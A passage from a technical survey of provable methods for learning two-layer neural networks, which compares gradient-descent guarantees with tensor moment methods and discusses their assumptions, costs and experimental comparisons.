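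The theorem also predicts when the student learns each neuron. Shortly before that time, the student has made almost no visible progress on the neuron, and shortly afterwards it has the right direction and length. If the i-th coefficient is proportional to 1/i, the student learns the tenth neuron about ten times later than the first. In a very wide teacher, the neurons after the tenth account for 5.8% of the total squared coefficients, and those after the hundredth account for 0.6%. The loss therefore falls roughly in inverse proportion to training time, although the student learns each neuron suddenly. Ren and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for neural scaling laws, the smooth improvement of large networks with more data and computation.

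The result excludes ReLUs. It requires an even activation with an information exponent above 2, so that the student neurons barely move during the search and hardly interfere with one another. It also requires an input dimension above 10⁴⁰ for ten neurons and a failure probability of 10%, if the constants in the stated condition are set to 1. The rates may well hold for much smaller dimensions, but this proof doesn't show it.

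### Training both layers on a linear target

Two recent papers analyse ReLU students that learn both layers, without tying the output coefficients to the lengths of the hidden weights, but only for a very simple target, the linear function w·x. This function equals σ(w·x) − σ(−w·x), so two ReLUs of opposite sign are enough to represent it.

In *When Both Layers Learn*, Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026) prove that a two-neuron student converges to this solution from small random weights, using a number of examples proportional to d. Gradient descent reuses the same examples throughout, and after a short initial period the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The landscape has infinitely many flat saddle points where gradient descent could get stuck. For example, 3σ(w·x) − 2σ(w·x) is correct whenever w·x is positive and zero everywhere else. Both neurons are off on the inputs where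 this function is wrong, so the gradient is zero. The theorem assumes that the two output coefficients start with opposite signs. In the experiments by Tinaz and colleagues, gradient descent got stuck when the coefficients started with the same sign, which happens half the time when the signs are random.

Wider students usually start with both signs, but they can represent the target in infinitely many ways. If p + q = w, then

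σ(p·x) − σ(−p·x) + σ(q·x) − σ(−q·x) = w·x

is an exact fit, even if none of the four neurons points along w or −w. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, prove that SGD from very small initial weights avoids such solutions and turns every neuron towards w or −w. The reason is that, while the student's output is negligible, the target's average pull on a hidden weight vector v_j is E[(w·x)x over inputs with v_j·x > 0] = w/2, multiplied by that neuron's output coefficient. The pull has the same strength and direction wherever v_j points, so there is no search phase.

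For a root-mean-square error proportional to ε, the theorem requires about d/ε² examples and d²/ε³ steps, ignoring logarithms. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 10⁴ examples and 10⁷ steps. Least squares would find the same function exactly from 100 examples, so the result is useful for understanding SGD but not for learning linear functions.

### What the proofs about gradient descent assume

Like most of the provable methods, all of these guarantees assume standard Gaussian inputs and exact labels from a teacher network. For targets more complicated than a linear function, they also assume positive output coefficients. Li, Ma and Zhang require perpendicular weight vectors, as do Ren and colleagues. Ge and colleagues require them too in the basic version of their theorem. The two-neuron result allows other angles between the weight vectors but uses the population loss.

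Some results assume an easier starting point. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), the student starts with all but one of the teacher's neurons already learned, and idealised training then recovers the optimal weights from a number of examples proportional to d. Li and colleagues report that earlier analyses of training for ReLU teachers with more than one neuron either started near a solution or needed exponentially wide students.

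No theorem yet seems to show that ordinary gradient descent, from a random start and with a student of polynomial width, learns a ReLU teacher with three or more linearly independent weight vectors that aren't perpendicular. The tensor algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues covers this case if the vectors are well conditioned, but it requires the input distribution to be known. Gradient descent runs without this knowledge, and only the proofs about it assume Gaussian inputs.

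## The guarantees side by side, and why practice uses gradient descent

The table compares the six kinds of method from the earlier sections. As before, κ and λ measure the conditioning of the hidden weight vectors, and ρ measures how strongly the activation curves the loss.

| Method | Inputs assumed | Conditions on weight vectors | Signs of output coefficients | What it returns | Dependence on d, k and ε |
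|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor factorisation (Janzamin and colleagues) | Any smooth density the learner knows | Linearly independent, or their tensor products are if k > d | Any in the theorem, but whitening needs all second-order terms to have one sign | Weights, biases, coefficients | About kd³/ε² examples, times powers of the singular values |
| Tensor start, then descent on squared loss (Zhong and colleagues) | Gaussian, exact labels | Linearly independent | Any | Weights, coefficients | d · log(1/ε) · poly(k, λ) examples |
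| Tensor start, then descent on cross-entropy (Fu and colleagues) | Gaussian, labels 0 or 1 | Linearly independent, length at most 1 | All equal to 1/k | Weights | About dk⁵ log²d examples for convexity and dk^4.5/ε² for accuracy, each times (κ²λ/ρ)² |
| Designed loss G (Ge and colleagues) | Gaussian | Linearly independent | Positive | Weights, coefficients | Unspecified polynomial in d and 1/ε |
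| Subspace methods (Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020; Diakonikolas and Kane) | Gaussian | None | Positive, or any in the later version | A function that predicts well | Time poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^O(k²) if positive, (dk/ε)^O(k) otherwise |
| Fully polynomial (Diakonikolas and colleagues; Zheng) | Gaussian | None | Positive | A function that predicts well | poly(d, k, 1/ε), exponents not stated |

The error ε measures error in the weights for Zhong et al., Fu et al. and Ge et al., and error in the predictions in the other rows. Only the first method allows biases. The last two methods need no condition on the weight vectors, but they don't guarantee recovering them.

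Practitioners run gradient descent on an ordinary loss, starting from random weights, and none of the rows describes this. This has several possible explanations, some better than others.

### Memory and data

A common objection is that moment tensors are too big. A 28 × 28 grey image, the format of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, has 784 inputs, and a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072. The table assumes 4 bytes per number. Moment tensors are symmetric, so most of their entries are repeats and a program only has to store the distinct ones.

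| Inputs | Order | Entries | Distinct entries | Memory for distinct entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 3 | 4.8 × 10⁸ | 8.1 × 10⁷ | 0.3 GB |
| 784 | 4 | 3.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 63 GB |
| 3,072 | 3 | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | 4.8 × 10⁹ | 19 GB |
| 3,072 | 4 | 8.9 × 10¹³ | 3.7 × 10¹² | 15 TB |

The first tensor fits on a phone. The last one doesn't fit in the memory of an ordinary computer, and ReLU networks without biases need a fourth-order tensor. By comparison, the hidden weights of a network with 3,072 inputs and 100 neurons take up 1.2 MB.

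However, a program doesn't have to store the tensor, as NN-LIFT shows for Gaussian inputs. Janzamin and colleagues suggest running a few power iterations on each small batch and using the result as the starting point for the next. They also cite sketching, which compresses a tensor by adding its entries together in random groups with random signs. Its running time grows only linearly with d and n.

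The batch version is closer to ordinary training than it looks. For a unit vector u, the power-iteration vector T(I, u, u) is one third of the gradient of

E[y((u·x)³ − 3‖u‖²(u·x))]

with respect to u. Each step therefore computes a gradient, as SGD does, but for a different objective. (Inputs that aren't Gaussian can cost more. If the learner models them with a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple network that represents a probability distribution, the work is multiplied by the number of hidden units in that model.)

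The main difficulty is noise in the estimated third-order tensor. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with d = 784, the labels have mean square 1, and there are n = 60,000 examples, as in the MNIST training set. The squared errors in the estimated entries then add up to about d³/n, or 8,000, while the squares of the true entries add up to at most 6. Much of this error is in directions that don't affect the decomposition, but it shows why a method that never stores the tensor can still need a huge number of examples. The bound for NN-LIFT came to a billion examples in a much smaller case.

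Zhong and colleagues call a requirement of d³ examples potentially intractable in practice, and their subspace step addresses the problem well. The same sum of squared errors falls from 8,000 to about 0.02 if the learner knows the ten-dimensional subspace that contains the weight vectors, and finding that subspace requires only a d × d matrix. So memory is a weak explanation for the gap between theory and practice. The number of examples is a stronger one, at least for methods that work in all d dimensions.

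### Real inputs and real labels

Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that texts, images and videos are clearly not Gaussian and don't even have a simple generative model. This matters because the moment formulas can go badly wrong on other inputs. Suppose that the coordinates of x are independent with variance 1, but each follows a double-exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Suppose also that every label is 1, so there is nothing to learn. The fourth-order Gaussian formula should give zero. Instead, each coordinate contributes

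E[x⁴ − 6x² + 3] = 6 − 6 + 3 = 3,

and the result is 3 Σ e_q^⊗4, where e_q is the unit vector along the q-th axis. A tensor method would "find" d perpendicular neurons in data that contain none. Subtracting the average label first removes this particular error, but similar ones remain whenever the labels vary with x.

The remedy is to use the correct score function, if the learner can get it. Janzamin and colleagues mention denoising auto-encoders, which are networks that learn to remove added noise from their inputs. When the noise is small, such a network approximately learns the first-order score function, and a recursive formula then gives the higher orders:

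S_m(x) = −S_(m−1)(x) ⊗ ∇log p(x) − ∇S_(m−1)(x).

The third-order score function requires differentiating the learned function twice, which can greatly magnify errors. An error of 0.01 sin(100z) never exceeds 0.01, but its second derivative reaches 100. Some data have no score function at all. The corner pixels of handwritten digits are blank in every image, so without added noise the images have no density in 784 dimensions.

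The method of Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues requires the input distribution only to be symmetric. An image dataset can be made symmetric by adding each picture's negative, with the colours inverted, which people can still label. But in their model, the labels at x and −x differ by AWx. If people give a picture and its negative the same label, then AW must be zero, which contradicts the assumption that A and W have full rank. The method also needs at least as many outputs as hidden neurons, so a classifier for ten digits could have at most ten hidden neurons.

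Real labels are also a problem, because no small network generated them. Janzamin and colleagues reply that if no network of the chosen size fits the labels well, the trained classifier would perform poorly anyway. That's fair, but their theorem needs much more than a reasonably good fit. In their own example, the target is made of Gaussian bumps. The sum of the bumps' weights, each multiplied by the bump's sharpness, has to shrink polynomially as d or k grows, so the target has to become flatter. Zheng's bound for arbitrary labels is also useful only when the mismatch is tiny.

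The theorems about gradient descent make the same kinds of assumptions, so they don't apply to real data either. But even without those assumptions, gradient descent's steps are chosen to reduce the error on the examples it is given. A moment method solves equations that hold only if the assumptions do, and otherwise its answer may have little to do with the best-fitting network. This seems to be the strongest of the explanations, although it rests on argument rather than measurement.

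### Low error without the true weights

Most people who train a network want accurate predictions and never look at its hidden weights. A student can predict well without matching the teacher, as Safran and Shamir's stuck students did. Adding neurons also makes training less likely to get stuck. Ge and colleagues mention other changes that make networks easier to train, including batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Practitioners therefore also do a kind of landscape design, usually by changing the network rather than the loss.

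Zhong and colleagues' 2017 objection to most guarantees for over-parameterised networks now looks too strong. They argued that these guarantees needed more parameters than examples, which would probably lead to overfitting. The survey *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) gives benign overfitting, where a model fits its training data almost perfectly and still predicts well on new data, as an example of how practical methods exploit the structure of a problem.

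Still, good predictions sometimes require the right weights. Mondelli and Montanari, whose hardness result for polynomial activations appeared earlier, used SGD to learn teacher networks with 50 Gaussian inputs, the activation tanh(5z/2), and 50, 350 or 2,500 neurons. They built the teachers' hidden weights from random blocks of 50 perpendicular vectors. The weights became harder to learn as the number of neurons grew, and the trained network predicted well on new inputs if and only if it had learned the weights accurately.

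For the largest teacher, this difficulty isn't surprising. Its unit weight vectors contain 122,500 free numbers, while a third-order tensor in 50 dimensions has only 22,100 distinct entries, so the third-order moment can't determine the weights. But predicting the labels doesn't require the weights. If the output coefficients are all 1, a linear function explains about 81% of the variance of the labels and a cubic polynomial about 91%, by a calculation from the Hermite coefficients. Least squares can fit that polynomial's 23,426 coefficients without finding any of the weight vectors. The experiment therefore links prediction to recovery for SGD on this kind of network, but other learners may predict well without recovering the weights.

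### Deeper networks

Practitioners also usually want more than one hidden layer. Zhong and colleagues note that shallow networks don't match deep ones in practice, and that some functions computed by a small deep network need exponentially many neurons in a shallow one.

The moment identity changes when there is a second hidden layer. The final output is now a nonlinear function of the first-layer neurons σ(w_i·x), and differentiating it three times produces terms that mix different neurons. For smooth activations, the third-order moment becomes

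E[y S_3(x)] = Σ G_ijl w_i ⊗ w_j ⊗ w_l,

where the sum runs over all triples of first-layer neurons, and the number G_ijl depends on the rest of the network. With one hidden layer, G_ijl is zero unless i, j and l are equal, which leaves one rank-one term per neuron. With two, ten first-layer neurons can produce 220 different coefficients instead of ten.

This more general form is called a Tucker decomposition, and Borsoi and colleagues stress that it isn't unique. If we replace the w_i with any other basis of the subspace they span, we can adjust the coefficients so that the tensor stays the same. So the moment can reveal the subspace but no longer identifies the neurons. Borsoi and colleagues say the limited flexibility of rank-one decompositions is one reason so many results cover only one hidden layer. A different format, Paratuck-2, is linked to the derivatives of deeper networks and has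 uniqueness guarantees, but it is hard to compute.

Janzamin and colleagues propose learning a deep network one layer at a time but leave the guarantees as an open problem. Even if the learner could find the first layer, the inputs to the second would have no density, and therefore no score function, because a ReLU without a bias outputs exactly zero on half of all Gaussian inputs.

Gradient descent needs only the chain rule, so the same program trains networks of any depth. It has no general guarantee for deeper networks, and the hardness results for two hidden layers apply to every polynomial-time method. Depth is a good reason not to train a modern image classifier with NN-LIFT, but it doesn't explain why people also use gradient descent for networks with one hidden layer.

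### What the experiments compare

A sample bound gives a number of examples that is enough, but a method may need far fewer. In experiments, the method for symmetric inputs needed only a few times as many examples as parameters, although its bound grows like d¹³k³. Huge bounds alone are therefore not a good reason to reject the provable methods.

Only experiments can settle how the methods compare, and few exist. The table lists the most direct ones. In each, the student had the same number of neurons as the teacher.

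| Test | Teacher | Alternative method | Gradient descent from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 10 inputs, 5 squared ReLUs, 10,000 examples | Tensor start, then descent: converged fastest | Didn't converge, except when given the correct output coefficients |
| Zhang and colleagues | ReLUs with known coefficients of 1 | Tensor start, then descent: converged | Converged, but was behind early on |
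| Ge and colleagues | 50 inputs, 50 perpendicular ReLUs | Loss G: found the teacher | Found the teacher in none of 5 runs |
| Fornasier and colleagues | 50 inputs, 1,000 hyperbolic tangents | Hessians from queries: found all weights in under 5 minutes | Failed even after 50 minutes |

Ge and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues plot the errors in these comparisons but don't give final figures. The results appear to favour the alternatives, but the first two tests compare starting points, since gradient descent does most of the fitting after the tensor step. In the third, each step on G used 1,024 times as many examples as a step on the squared loss. More data probably wouldn't have helped the squared-loss runs, though, because they had already stopped improving. In the fourth, the alternative method could choose its own inputs.

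These tests also omit the comparison that matters most to practitioners, between the prediction error of a moment method and that of gradient descent on a wider network. All of them use synthetic data from a teacher network, and head-to-head tests on real data are hard to find. Gradient descent would very likely do better on real data, because the moment methods depend so strongly on the input distribution, but this is an inference that nobody seems to have tested.

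### Where the provable methods could be useful

Sometimes the goal is to learn the weights themselves, for example when each neuron stands for a real mechanism that a scientist wants to identify. Extra neurons are then a problem, because a wider student can represent the same function with infinitely many sets of weights. Ge and colleagues suggest their method for applications that need the true parameters, since it works without over-parameterisation. Tensors suit this purpose because their decompositions are usually unique. Borsoi and colleagues report that a general d × d × d tensor can have a unique decomposition with up to roughly d²/3 components, or about 3,300 when d = 100. The limit is about half that for symmetric tensors like the moments here, and efficient algorithms can handle far fewer components.

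A guaranteed starting point can also help, though random restarts are a strong alternative. In Safran and Shamir's experiments with ten neurons, 34.6% of runs ended at a proven spurious minimum. If the other runs all succeeded, four random starts would have an almost 99% chance of including at least one success, which a learner could identify by its error on fresh examples. With 20 neurons, 94% of runs got stuck, so a 95% chance of at least one success would take 49 starts. The advantage of a reliable start should therefore grow with the number of neurons.

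The tensor start can also fail when data are scarce. In some of the settings Zhong and colleagues tested, it got the signs of the output coefficients wrong in at least one of ten trials. More examples made it more accurate, and the number needed for a given accuracy grew roughly in proportion to d.

Finally, some learners know the input distribution because they chose it, as in polls and drug trials. Such studies meet the assumption about inputs, but a trial with a few thousand participants is far too small for NN-LIFT's bound. A computer simulation is more promising because it can label millions of inputs drawn from any distribution the learner chooses. It can also answer queries, and if the answers are exact, the query algorithm for ReLU networks needs no condition on the weight vectors or the signs of the coefficients.
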